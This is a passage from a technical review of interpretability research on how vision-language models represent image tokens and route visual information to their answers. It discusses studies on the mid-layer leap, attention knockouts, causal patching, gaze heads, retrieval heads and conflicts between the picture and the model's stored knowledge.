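The correction hardly helped, perhaps because it is still meant to predict the model's next word. For an image patch showing the printed word "couch", LatentLens gave "couch", while the logit lens gave "es" or "potato", which could follow "couch" in text.

DINOv2 learned from images without text, yet its tokens are as interpretable as those of the other encoders. Models that use it write worse captions, scoring 4.4 out of 10 compared with 6.8 for models that use CLIP or SigLIP. A token can therefore resemble a relevant word and still lack details that a good caption needs.

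The connector's training task matters more. When Krojer and colleagues trained it to answer only whether an object was at the top or bottom of the picture, the share of interpretable tokens fell from 72 to 38 per cent. The remaining matches were mostly generic words such as "upper" and "background". Image tokens seem to resemble specific words because captioning rewards that resemblance, which not every visual task requires.

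The results also qualify the conclusion that image tokens are not yet words when they enter the language model. Schwettmann and colleagues reached that conclusion by comparing image tokens with GPT-J's embedding matrix. By the same comparison, 34 to 62 per cent of tokens are interpretable in the models built on OLMo, starting at the input, but fewer than 20 per cent are in those built on Qwen2.

### The mid-layer leap

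The saved text vectors come from several layers, so Krojer and colleagues could also check which layer's text vectors an image token most resembles. In OLMo with SigLIP, most of the closest matches for image tokens at the input come from layer 8. In Qwen2 with SigLIP, the closest matches come from layer 16, whichever layer the image token is from. Krojer and colleagues call this the mid-layer leap. They found it in all six public VLMs they tested, although in Qwen2-VL-7B the leap is only to layer 4. The layer numbers are approximate because the saved text vectors cover only eight layers.

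In VLMs with a frozen language model, a text token's cosine similarity to its own input vector often falls below 0.4 by layer 4, while an image token's often stays above 0.8 through the middle layers. A likely reason is that the image encoder has already added context to each patch, as the early layers of the language model do for words. But in Qwen2-VL-7B, whose language model was also trained on images, the image tokens' similarity to their input falls to 0.10 by the last layer.

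In a November 2026 correction, Krojer and colleagues reported that in three of the public models, a few text vectors, known as hubs, had become the closest match for most image tokens, whatever the picture showed. In a simplified example of how this can happen, a dog patch has the vector (5, 1) and a car patch (5, −1), while the text vectors are (1, 1) for "dog", (1, −1) for "car" and (2, 0) for a comma. The dog patch has a cosine similarity of 0.83 with "dog" but 0.98 with the comma, because its large first entry dominates. The comma is also the closest match for the car patch.

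The correction subtracts the average of each entry and divides by its spread, separately for image and text vectors. In the example, subtracting the averages is enough. The dog patch becomes (0, 1), "dog" becomes (−0.33, 1) and the comma becomes (0.67, 0), so the patch's cosine is now 0.95 with "dog" and 0 with the comma. In the three real models, the correction raised the share of interpretable tokens to roughly 50 to 80 per cent across all layers. The overall figure of 68 per cent comes from uncorrected results, so it is probably too low.

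Hubs might also create a false mid-layer leap, since a few hubs from layer 16 would make every image token seem to match that layer. But they can't explain most of the leap in Qwen2 with SigLIP, where 74 per cent of tokens were interpretable. A hub gives the same word for every patch, which would rarely fit the picture.

### How "late" and "from the start" fit together

A text vector represents roughly a word piece at the input, a word in context in the middle layers, and a prediction of the next word at the end. Comparing image tokens with the embedding matrix tests whether they resemble word pieces, while the logit lens tests whether they resemble next-word predictions. Venhoff and colleagues used SAEs to compare image tokens with text vectors from the same layer. If an image token at layer 2 resembles text from layer 8, an SAE trained only on layer 2 text should reconstruct it badly. The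 mid-layer leap therefore predicts the early mismatch they found.

The layers don't match exactly, since layer 18 of 26 is proportionally deeper than layers 8 to 16 in models with about 30 layers. Vector length may explain some of the difference, and so may the use of a small model with a single-matrix connector. Rescaling image tokens from the input to the length of text vectors, then passing them through a middle layer's SAE, would directly test the effect of vector length.

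Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, worked in the opposite direction, from text to pictures. They took the vector for a concept such as "Jupiter" at a given layer of Gemma 3 and adjusted an image's pixels until its representation lined up with that vector. At layer 1, more than half of the resulting images showed recognisable features of the chosen animal, activity or season. Pictures and text vectors must therefore resemble each other somewhat even in early layers, at least in Gemma 3, which was trained on both pictures and text. But the method shows only that some image can produce a matching vector, not that an ordinary photo of Jupiter would.

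### Skipping the early layers

If image tokens enter the language model in a form that suits its middle layers, they should be able to skip the early ones. Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, tested this by copying the image tokens unchanged past a range of layers and preventing the text from attending to them there. They scaled performance so that 0 is the score with no access to the image at any layer and 1 is the intact model's score. LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B and InternVL2-8B all stayed above 0.9 when the image tokens skipped the first six layers. By contrast, performance on language tasks collapsed when text tokens skipped just a few early layers.

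Skipping five layers at a time did the most damage around layer 8 in LLaVA, 12 in InternVL2 and 16 in OneVision. In OneVision, blocking attention from text to image between layers 6 and 12 did no harm, but skipping those layers did. Those layers must therefore process the image tokens in some useful way before the text tokens use them.

In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B so that the image tokens entered at a later layer. The scores are out of 100, and the average also includes tests of reading text and avoiding invented details.

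| Layer where image tokens enter | General questions | Locating objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input (original model) | 58.7 | 54.0 | 52.7 |
| 4 | 58.7 | 56.4 | 53.2 |
| 5 | 58.4 | 56.8 | 53.3 |
| 6 | 58.0 | 56.0 | 52.9 |
| 8 | 57.9 | 52.7 | 51.9 |
| 10 | 57.0 | 52.0 | 51.3 |

Inserting image tokens at layers 4 to 6 does not harm performance overall and makes the model better at locating objects. This skill accounts for almost all of the gain in the average score, so early layers may disturb spatial information in particular.

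Fan and colleagues link the small role of early layers to the length of the image vectors. If a layer adds an update of length 1 at right angles to a vector of length 1, the vector turns by 45 degrees, but the same update turns a vector of length 100 by only 0.6 degrees. When they shrank the image vectors to a hundredth of their length, the early layers changed them much more and LLaVA's image understanding got worse. However, LLaVA had never been trained on such short image vectors, which could also explain the drop.

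Palacios and colleagues also studied what training changes. They compared the vector at the *last* position of a prompt that contained a picture with the vector for the same prompt with a caption in its place. For each of $N$ prompts, they found the nearest neighbour $n_i$ among the picture versions, then its rank $r_i$ among the neighbours of the caption version:

$$\Delta_{\text{img}\to\text{text}} = \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i .$$

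If the average rank is 5 among 100 prompts, $\Delta$ is 0.1, whereas unrelated neighbours would give about 1. Training on questions about pictures lowered $\Delta$ most in the middle layers. This result concerns the position where the answer forms, so it doesn't conflict with the early resemblance that Krojer and colleagues found in the image tokens.

Training only those middle layers worked nearly as well as training all of them. When Palacios and colleagues trained the connector and layers 6 to 16 of LLaVA-7B, the model reached 98.9 per cent of the fully trained model's performance. Training the other 21 layers instead gave 93.7 per cent. In OneVision-4B, training the middle half of the layers gave 100.4 per cent, and training the outer half gave 98.0 per cent. The middle layers' advantage was larger on tests that models do poorly on without the picture.

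### Which image tokens carry content

Fan and colleagues found that about 40 per cent of LLaVA-1.5's image tokens are nearly the same for every picture. They divide these into "sink" tokens, some of which attract a lot of attention despite carrying little content, and "dead" tokens, which attract very little. The remaining 60 per cent are "alive" and carry information specific to the picture. Removing the dead tokens, about 30 per cent of the total, raised LLaVA's average score from 52.7 to 53.7, while removing the same number of other tokens lowered it to 50.1.

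This waste seems to come from LLaVA's image encoder. According to the supplement to *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL don't have the same repetitive groups of tokens. The 60 per cent figure therefore doesn't apply to VLMs in general.

A single alive token can encode several things at once. Fan and colleagues made pictures in which a small object fitted inside a single patch. LLaVA recognised six of the objects, and for five of those it also answered questions about colour and number correctly. Few tokens resemble the name of the object they show, however. Fan and colleagues compared tokens on labelled objects with the embedding matrix. The correct label was among the five closest entries for about 2 per cent of tokens at the input and 10 per cent after layer 7. These figures are much lower than Krojer and colleagues' because Fan and colleagues counted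 only the exact label, whereas Krojer and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge matches and counted any related word.

Whether the language model needs to process these tokens further depends on the task. Fan and colleagues retrained LLaVA without attention between image tokens, and separately without the MLP's updates to them. Scores on general questions fell by less than one point, but the score for locating objects dropped from 54.0 to 37.2 in one case and to 50.6 in the other. The main paper attributes the larger drop to removing attention, while the supplement attributes it to removing the MLP updates, so it is unclear which matters more.

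### Attention to image tokens

Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) propose in *Process then Retrieve* that image tokens receive less attention than text tokens because they are already rich in meaning when they enter the language model. They studied PaliGemma-3B, which has 18 layers, using samples of 100 to 200 pictures. For each picture, they chose eight words from the caption, found the image token most similar to each word, and replaced it with the word's vector. Attention to those positions rose in early, middle and late layers. They argue that the model attends more to text because text needs more processing.

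The experiment doesn't rule out simpler causes, because a word vector among image tokens differs from its neighbours in length and direction as well as in how much processing it needs. Replacing image tokens with unrelated words, or with word vectors rescaled to the length of image tokens, would help separate these causes.

The difference in attention between text and image tokens is also less clear than it looks. PaliGemma's last position gives each text token an average weight of about 0.005 and each image token less than 0.001 in most layers. But there are 1,024 image tokens, so at 0.0005 each they would receive about half of all the attention. At the reported peak of 0.0013 each, their weights would total 1.33. Attention weights can't total more than 1, so the averages or the token count must be wrong. In Qwen2-VL-2B, text positions give more attention to the average image token (0.0032)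 than to the average text token (0.0012).

Shanbhag and colleagues also copied PaliGemma's vectors from layers 2 to 4 into layers 15 to 17. This hardly changed the output when done at the image positions, but changed it completely when done at the text positions. They take this as evidence that image tokens barely change between layers. However, the text positions include the one where the model produces its answer, so overwriting them was bound to affect the output more. The necessary information from the image tokens may also have reached the text positions before layer 15.

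### Properties without a matching word

Any method that describes image tokens in words can miss properties that are hard to put into words. Kitano, Nishida and colleagues (2026) instead used independent component analysis (ICA) in *Beyond the Vocabulary*, a method for finding directions whose values are statistically independent. They applied ICA to the image tokens of 740 photos at each layer of Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, and interpreted each direction from the 100 tokens with the highest values along it.

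Some directions correspond to objects, such as broccoli or zebras. Others correspond to places in the picture, such as the upper left, regardless of what the picture shows there. There were also directions for colours, including black, but these were illustrated only with examples. Most of an object direction's top 100 tokens had to show the same kind of object, and a position direction's top tokens had to be close together in the picture.

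In all three models, object directions were common in early layers and rarer in the middle. They became more common again in the late layers of LLaVA and Gemma, but not of Qwen, where position directions became more common instead. Where object directions are rarer, the object information may still be present but spread over several directions. The main analysis used 740 directions for 740 photos, so a direction that picked out a single photo full of zebras could count as a zebra direction. The researchers repeated the analysis of Qwen with 74 directions and found the same overall trends.

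### Resemblance and use

LatentLens shows that image tokens resemble words in context, but not that the model uses this resemblance. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the resemblance affects the model's output, and Kitano and colleagues say the same about their directions. Neo and colleagues' replacement experiment shows that LLaVA needs the tokens that cover an object, and their attention experiments suggest that it uses them mainly in the middle to late layers. But replacing a token removes everything it contains, including whatever doesn't resemble a word, so the replacement experiment doesn't show whether LLaVA uses the resemblance.

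The supplement to *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* includes a case where a token's closest words differ from the information the model uses. LLaVA correctly answered that a digit 9 was green, although the closest words for the digit's token were about numbers and did not mention green at any layer. It still answered "green" after the researchers made the digit blue. It changed its answer only when they changed the background, so the answer had come from the digit's surroundings.

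A more precise test would remove only the direction that image tokens covering a clock share with the text vectors for "clock". If the model could no longer name the clock, but could still name it after losing a random direction of the same size instead, the resemblance would be part of how it recognises the object. If it named the clock as easily as before, the resemblance might be only a by-product of training on captions.

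## How visual information travels to the answer

When a model answers a question about a picture, its attention heads have to carry information from the image tokens at the front of the sequence to the last position, where the answer forms. If the question about the photo of a red square and a blue circle is "What colour is the square?", the colour can take two routes. In the direct route, the last token attends to the image tokens that cover the square and copies "red" from them. In the text-mediated route, a question token such as "square" first attends to those image tokens and stores the colour in its own vector, and the last token then copies it from there.

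Causal attention allows both routes when the image comes before the question. A model could use one route for colours and the other for positions, or use both at once. The first studies disagreed about which route models use.

### Opposite verdicts from the same method

Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to trace visual information through these models in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, using 9,700 factual questions about pictures. They found that LLaVA and a multimodal version of the small language model Phi-2 store the information they need in much earlier layers than text-only models do, and that a small, consistent subset of image tokens passes the picture's content to those layers. Neo and colleagues tested whether the last row of image tokens summarizes the picture in this way by blocking its attention to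 all the other image tokens. This did not change LLaVA-1.5's answers. But their questions only asked for the names of objects, so such a summary might still matter for factual questions.

Neo and colleagues' main knockout experiment supported the direct route. They asked LLaVA-1.5 questions such as "What is on the bed?" about 100 photos and supplied the start of the answer, "It is a". Then they blocked the last token from attending to the image tokens on the object and their immediate neighbours, about ten layers at a time. This made no difference in layers 1 to 10, but it cut performance to 82 per cent of normal in layers 15 to 24, and to 67 per cent when applied to all layers at once. Blocking the rest of the picture mattered most in the first ten layers, where performance fell to 88 per cent. They concluded that the model takes in context early and extracts information about the object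 from the object's image tokens in the middle to late layers.

That conclusion rests on the one third of answers that the model no longer got right. In the other two thirds, the model still named the object even though the last token could not access the object's image tokens at any layer. It must have guessed from the scene or received the information through other positions, possibly those of the question.

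In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) favored the text-mediated route. They tested the 40-layer model LLaVA-1.5-13B on six types of question from GQA, a collection of questions about real photos, with about 920 examples of each type. They blocked attention in windows of nine layers and measured the relative drop in the probability of the right answer.

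| Blocked attention | Layers with the largest effect | Fall in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Last token to picture | none for most question types | close to zero |
| Last token to question | middle | up to about 30% for questions about attributes |
| Question to picture | 0 to 4 | about 60% on average |
| Question to picture | around 10 | about 21% for four of the six types |

To find out what information the question tokens receive in each stage, Zhang and colleagues separated the image patches on the objects mentioned in the question from all the others. The other patches accounted for most of the early fall, and the objects' own patches for most of the later one. They infer that the question tokens first receive general information about the scene and then details of the relevant objects, before the result passes to the last token in the middle layers. Logit lens results at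 the last position are consistent with this order. The answer's probability rises from near zero to between 20 and 70 per cent around the middle of the network. The answer first appears in lowercase, and later layers capitalise it.

The early stage is less certain than the later one. An object usually covers a minority of the patches, so blocking all the others removes far more of the picture than blocking the object does. The early stage is also hard to reconcile with Palacios and colleagues' finding that LLaVA-1.5-7B does almost as well when text tokens can't attend to the image tokens in the first six layers. The model may explain some of this difference, since Zhang and colleagues found a weaker first stage in the 7B version. The measure may also explain some of it, because an answer's probability can fall by more than half without another word overtaking it. For the same reason, Zhang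 and colleagues' percentages can't be compared with Neo and colleagues' counts of correct answers.

A third knockout study supported the text-mediated route for longer answers. In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) blocked all generated tokens from attending to the image. The model still wrote descriptive answers, using only the visual information already in the question tokens.

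### Patching with paired pictures

All three studies relied on blocking attention. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, object that a knockout shows whether a model can manage without a route, which is different from whether it normally uses that route. They used causal patching instead, on pairs of pictures that share a question but have different answers. Their main model was Qwen3-VL-4B, and they compared three tasks:

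- **Recognition:** "What is the shape of the object in the image?"
- **Spatial relations:** "Where is the circle in relation to the square?"
- **Localisation:** "Where is the circle in the image?"

The synthetic pictures show one or two coloured shapes on a white background, and the two pictures in a pair differ only in the shape or position that the question is about. For natural photos, the researchers tested position by mirroring a photo so that "left" became "right", and tested recognition by pairing photos of different objects that share a question, such as "What is the person holding?". They kept only pairs where the model answered correctly for both pictures.

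At a chosen layer, the researchers swapped in the other picture's vectors for one group of tokens: all the image tokens, all the question tokens or the last token. They then measured how far the probability of the other picture's answer rose. If that probability is $p_{\text{original}}$ in a normal run on the original picture, $p_{\text{patched}}$ after the swap and $p_{\text{other}}$ in a normal run on the other picture, the restoration score is

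$$\text{restoration} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{original}}}{p_{\text{other}} - p_{\text{original}}} .$$

Suppose the probability of "right" is 0.05 for the original photo and 0.95 for its mirror image. If patching raises the first probability to 0.50, the score is 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.5. A score of 1 means the replaced vectors carry everything needed to change the answer.

In the most direct comparison, the researchers replaced the question tokens' vectors at every layer with vectors computed from a different picture, and left the image tokens unchanged. The image tokens might then come from a picture with a circle on the left, while the question tokens carry information from one with the circle on the right. The model's answer shows which set of tokens it follows.

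| Task | Pictures | Pairs | Answer follows the image tokens | Answer follows the question tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | synthetic | 200 | 100% | 0% |
| Recognition | natural | 61 | 96.7% | 3.3% |
| Spatial relations | synthetic | 200 | 2.0% | 98.0% |
| Spatial relations | natural | 959 | 8.6% | 91.4% |
| Localisation | synthetic | 200 | 100% | 0% |
| Localisation | natural | 1,770 | 10.1% | 89.9% |

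Patching one layer at a time shows at which layers the information moves. For spatial relations, replacing the image tokens changes the answer only in the earlier layers. Replacing the question tokens changes it in the middle layers, and replacing the last token changes it in the layers after that. For recognition, replacing the question tokens has no effect at any layer.

The switch in localisation is the oddest result. Salazar and colleagues suggest that it occurs because a real scene contains distractors, so the model has to find the object before it can report its position, whereas a lone shape on a white background needs no search. Their synthetic pictures with two shapes could test this explanation if the question asked for the position of only one shape.

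The pattern held in larger versions of Qwen3-VL, with 8 and 32 billion parameters. It was weakest in the 8B model on synthetic spatial relations, where 79.5 per cent of answers followed the question tokens. InternVL3.5-4B behaved similarly. LLaVA-1.5-7B did too, except that it used the text-mediated route for localisation even in synthetic pictures.

The wording of the task can also change the route. When the prompt listed the possible answers, as in "Answer only with circle, square, star, triangle", recognition became partly text-mediated, and replacing the question's vectors in the middle layers often changed the answer. The model may be matching the listed words against the picture. Listing the options did not change the main route for the other two tasks, and neither did paraphrasing the questions.

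This explains much of the conflict between the knockout results. Neo and colleagues asked the model to name an object without offering options, the case where patching finds the direct route. Three of Zhang and colleagues' six question types offered options, as in "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?", and others required the model to compare objects or locate them in a photo. The only type in which the picture made a slight direct contribution to the answer offered no options.

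### Rerouting after a knockout

Even when the model follows the image tokens, the question tokens may also contain the answer. To check, Salazar and colleagues replaced the picture with random noise, which left nothing useful in the image tokens. At every layer, they then inserted the question tokens' vectors from a run on the real picture. Qwen3-VL-4B still answered every synthetic question correctly when choosing among the valid answers, and between 82 and 96 per cent of the natural ones. These included recognition questions. The question tokens had therefore contained the object's identity too, and the model had followed the image tokens whenever the two disagreed.

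They also repeated the knockouts, blocking each connection at all layers. The figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Task and pictures | Last token can't read the picture | Question can't read the picture | Last token can't read the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, synthetic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recognition, natural | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Spatial relations, synthetic | 0.0 | −10.5 | 0.0 |
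| Spatial relations, natural | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
| Localisation, synthetic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Localisation, natural | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |

Blocking the direct route did not harm recognition, even though patching had shown that recognition uses it. The model used the information in the question tokens instead. Researchers have found similar backup mechanisms in text-only language models, but those usually make up for only part of the loss.

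The knockout alone can't establish that the last token never reads an object's identity from the picture, because an ablation only shows what a model could do without a component. Patching comes closer to showing what the model does when everything is intact. The numbers in the last column may also be small because the researchers left the formatting tokens around the question untouched, and these tokens could have passed the information on.

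Salazar and colleagues point out that some methods for reducing visual errors make the last token attend more to the picture, which strengthens only the direct route. They suggest that strengthening the question tokens' access to the picture might work better for questions about spatial relations, but they haven't tried it.

### What patching can get wrong

Replacing the question's vectors while keeping the original image tokens makes the two sources conflict, and the result shows which one the answer follows. In an ordinary run the two sources agree, and the last token may well draw on both, so "100 per cent direct" doesn't mean that the question tokens contribute nothing.

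Patching suggests that LLaVA-1.5-7B also recognises objects through the direct route, but blocking attention gives a reason for caution. When Salazar and colleagues stopped the question tokens from attending to the picture, the model's accuracy on synthetic shapes fell from 100 to 24.5 per cent, the same as its score without a picture. The last token could still attend to the image tokens but apparently couldn't use them. The question tokens may have to read the picture first so that the last token can find the object, or the blocking may leave the question tokens in a state that later layers can't handle.

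The restoration score can also mislead. In the noise experiment, the right answer for synthetic localisation ranked highest among the four valid answers every time, yet the task scored only 0.08, which would suggest that the question tokens carried almost no information about the shape's position. The score was low because the model's most likely word was "center" in 399 of 400 cases, which left little probability for the right answer.

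A more basic problem is that a change in the answer doesn't show what the replaced vector contained. The vector could have held the answer itself or information about where to find it.

### A pointer to the right place

Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, designed their experiments to tell these apart. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B a strip of panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?". The prompt ended with "Answer:", so the colon was the last token before the model's answer.

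Suppose the star is in the second panel and contains a T. In another run, with a different strip and question, the answer is a D in the fourth panel. The researchers copy a vector from that run into the first. If the model now writes "D", the vector contained the finished answer. If it writes the letter in the fourth panel of the *first* strip, the vector contained a location, which they call a pointer. Vectors at the colon behaved like pointers in layers 23 to 29 and carried the finished letter in at least 95 per cent of cases from layer 30 on.

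The pointer passes through three groups of attention heads:

1. At the word "star", 16 binding heads in layers 15 to 21 match the word against the picture and store the location of the matching panel. Replacing their outputs moved the answer to the other run's panel in 85.9 per cent of cases.
2. At the colon, 16 relay heads, mostly in layers 19 to 23, fetch that location from the word "star". Replacing what they read moved the answer in 87.5 per cent of cases.
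3. Also at the colon, 32 gaze heads in layers 19 to 34 use the location in their queries and fetch the letter from the image tokens. Replacing their queries moved the answer in 74.0 per cent of cases.

This is a mixture of the two routes. The question tokens use the image to locate the relevant region, and the last token gets the content of that region from the image. This may also help explain Salazar and colleagues' results. For a question about *where* something is, the location stored in the question tokens is already most of the answer, so the last token needs less information directly from the image. For a question about *what* something is, the last token still needs that information.

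The model has a backup path here too. When the researchers blocked the gaze heads from the picture, 88.2 per cent of the answers stayed correct, because tokens between "star" and the colon had also picked up the letter. Only 2.6 per cent stayed correct when they blocked both paths.

When several panels contain the requested shape, the model lists their letters from left to right and has to keep track of how far it has got. Gandikota and colleagues found that the comma after each letter stores the position reached in the picture. They copied the comma's vector from a run that had listed panels 2 and 4 into a run that hadn't started its list, where the matching panels were 1, 2, 3 and 6. In 98.4 per cent of cases, the model continued with panel 6, the first match after panel 4. If the comma had stored a count of two letters, the model would have continued with panel 3. Something similar seems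 to happen with photos. When the researchers blocked the comma from attending to the object just described, the model named that object again in 79.6 per cent of cases.

The gaze heads retrieve something closer to a concept than to a word. Their combined output was nearly identical for questions about the same picture in two languages (cosine similarity 0.95), but less similar for questions about different pictures in one language (0.50). A separate group of 16 heads determines the language of the answer.

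### Steering the model's gaze

Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, had first found such heads by observing attention, without patching. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B comic strips of six panels and asked what was happening in each panel in turn. For every head they computed

$$\text{gaze score} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} A_{k,k} ,$$

where $A_{k,j}$ is the total attention from the last token to panel $j$ when the question is about panel $k$. A head scores high only if it attends strongly to the picture and shifts its attention to whichever panel the question names. The researchers kept the 100 highest-scoring of the model's 1,152 heads. While the model narrated a whole strip, these heads moved from panel to panel in step with the text.

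Then they forced the 100 heads to attend to one chosen panel and asked the model about the main event in the strip. The answer described the chosen panel in 83.1 per cent of cases, as judged by another language model, compared with 16.7 per cent expected by chance. The same intervention on random heads reached 14.6 per cent, and applying it to all heads produced gibberish.

This doesn't prove that the information took the direct route, because the researchers also redirected the heads while the model was processing the question. A second experiment gives better evidence because they intervened only at the tokens the model was generating, switching the target panel every 50 tokens. The model still described the panels in close to the scheduled order, with a rank correlation of 0.87, but it numbered its descriptions 1, 2, 3 regardless of which panel each one was about.

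The heads also work on ordinary photos. When Gandikota and Bau directed them to a particular object, the model named it in 76.5 per cent of cases, compared with 25.9 per cent for other heads. Redirection worked less often in LLaVA-1.5-13B (39.0 per cent) and LLaVA-NeXT-7B (35.3 per cent), and rarely in Bunny-3B (8.3 per cent). These three models keep the image encoder frozen during training. Ovis1.5, which starts from the same encoder as Bunny-3B but trains it further, reached 68.7 per cent. The researchers hypothesise that freezing the encoder weakens redirection, but the models differ in other ways too.

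Heads chosen by their attention are not always the ones that matter most. Gandikota and colleagues later used patching to find 32 gaze heads, 23 of which were among the original 100. In the task with letters, replacing the queries of these 32 heads moved the answer in 74.0 per cent of cases, compared with 64.2 per cent for the original 100.

Training on tasks can also shift attention slightly towards the image. In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B by trial and error on puzzles and navigation. Its accuracy on questions about the images it was shown rose by up to 11 percentage points, but the attention that an average image token received, relative to the average over all tokens, rose only from 0.34 to 0.36. Adding a fixed bias towards image tokens to the model before this training reproduced part of the gain in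 accuracy. The researchers chose the bias values that worked best, so the result shows that more attention to the image can help, but not that it explains most of the improvement.

### Heads that fetch visual evidence

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, investigated which attention heads a model needs. The model's first task was to draw a box around an object described in the text. For each head, they added up the attention from the output tokens to the image tokens inside the correct box, then averaged this over 200 examples. Attention from the output tokens identified important heads much more reliably than attention from the question. They then switched off the 20 highest-scoring heads, about 2 per cent of the total.

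Across eleven VLMs, this lowered accuracy by up to 80 percentage points, while switching off 20 random heads had little effect. The models still wrote correctly formatted coordinates, but the boxes were in the wrong place. The same heads turned out to matter for questions that don't involve boxes, as these scores for Qwen3-VL-8B show:

| Test | Intact | 20 random heads off | 20 retrieval heads off |
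|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes (VAW) | 74.8 | 74.3 | 51.0 |
| Spatial reasoning (Spatial457) | 78.2 | 76.4 | 36.9 |
| Counting (CountBenchQA) | 88.4 | 89.6 | 74.5 |
| Visual mathematics (MathVista) | 66.5 | 69.4 | 43.0 |

Asked about the colour of a bicycle in plain view, a model without these heads replied that the bicycle was not clearly visible.

Retrieval heads seem to come more from the language model than from its combination with an image encoder. Magma-8B and LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B have different encoders, but both build on Llama 3. Park and colleagues identified the retrieval heads in each model, then switched off the same heads in the other. Accuracy fell from 68.8 per cent to zero in Magma and from 85.8 to 5.8 per cent in LLaVA-NeXT. The heads may have learned to retrieve information from text before either model was trained on images. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) reports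 that some heads retrieve from both text and images, while others retrieve from only one.

LLaVA-NeXT therefore depends on a few heads to find things in a picture, although steering the gaze heads of another version of the model worked poorly. These findings are compatible because switching heads off tests whether they are necessary, while steering tests whether they are enough to determine what the model describes. If much of the visual information in LLaVA models travels through the question tokens, steering heads chosen for their attention at the last token may not be enough.

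Park and colleagues note that their scores measure where a head gets its evidence but not what it takes from there. A head that fetches a location and one that fetches a colour could have similar scores. Telling them apart would require the kind of patching that Gandikota and colleagues used.

### When stored knowledge overrides the picture

Some questions about a picture should be answered from general knowledge rather than from the picture itself. If a model sees a blue strawberry and is asked "What color is a strawberry usually?", it should answer "red". Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, tested five VLMs with 3 to 10 billion parameters on 469 pictures of recoloured objects. The models were right in most cases when asked for the colour in the picture, but only 17.7 to 55.7 per cent of the time when asked for the usual colour, mostly because they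 reported the colour they saw.

The researchers then took the cases in which a model answered both questions correctly, and patched the last token's vectors between the two runs. The picture stayed the same and only the question changed. Between 2.5 and 4.8 per cent of the attention heads had a marked effect, most of them in the second half of the network. A group of 8 to 24 heads per model pushed the answer towards that of the run they came from. Setting the outputs of this group to zero at the last position had very different effects on the two questions:

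| Question | Answers that changed to the other colour |
|---|---|
| Usual colour | 68–96% |
| Colour in the picture | 0.8–7.5% |

Lietzow and colleagues conclude that the models use the visible colour by default, and that stored knowledge can override it only through these few heads. Some of the heads, mostly earlier ones, control where information comes from. In Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, they attend less to the picture when the question is about the usual colour. In PaliGemma, they attend to the picture equally in both cases, so the difference must lie in what they extract from it. A few late heads write the colour word itself into the residual stream.

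The same procedure found nearly all of these heads again on pictures with other oddities, such as a snowplough clearing sand, so the heads are not specific to colour. Switching off the heads found on these pictures changed 38 to 59 per cent of the answers based on knowledge and 4 to 14 per cent of those based on the picture. These figures come from only 17 to 33 examples per model, and for LLaVA-NeXT the difference could be due to chance.

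It is uncertain how lopsided the contest is. The researchers selected heads that respond differently to "here" and "usually", so switching them off might mainly stop the model from registering that the question is about strawberries in general. When they kept the question fixed and changed the picture, the heads they found mattered more for visual answers, and switching them off changed up to 40.6 per cent of those answers in one model. Another possible explanation is that the visible colour can reach the last position along several paths, so it survives the loss of any small group of heads, even if the model normally relies on them.

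An earlier study, *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025), found a more even balance between the influence of the picture and that of stored knowledge. Some late heads strengthened what the picture shows and others strengthened stored knowledge, and intervening on them could shift the models' answers in either direction. Lietzow and colleagues propose isolating the conflict itself by combining both kinds of question with both normal and recoloured pictures, then looking for heads whose effect in the conflicting case exceeds the sum of the separate effects of the question and the picture.

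## How the design of a model changes where picture and text meet

Most experiments on how image information reaches the text used models that put image tokens in the same sequence as the words, so text can attend to the picture at any layer. Other designs allow this only at certain layers, or use a single vocabulary for images and text from the start. If the middle layers matter most in those models too, the cause is probably the language model rather than the way the picture enters it.

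### Gated cross-attention

In Flamingo and Llama 3.2 Vision, text positions query the picture through separate cross-attention layers. With $\mathbf{h}_i$ as the running vector at text position $i$ and $\mathbf{v}_1, \dots, \mathbf{v}_M$ as the image encoder's vectors, such a layer computes

$$\beta_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{W}_Q\mathbf{h}_i \cdot \mathbf{W}_K\mathbf{v}_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m=1}^{M}\exp(\mathbf{W}_Q\mathbf{h}_i \cdot \mathbf{W}_K\mathbf{v}_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \mathbf{h}_i' = \mathbf{h}_i + \tanh(g)\,\mathbf{W}_O\sum_{j=1}^{M}\beta_{ij}\,\mathbf{W}_V\mathbf{v}_j .$$

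The gate $g$ is a single trained number, which tanh squeezes into the range from −1 to 1. It starts at 0, so the layer adds nothing at first. At $g = 0.5$ the layer adds 46 per cent of what it has fetched. In the first training step only the gate can change, because the factor of zero cancels any effect of the layer's matrices on the output. The matrices start to change once the gate has moved away from 0.

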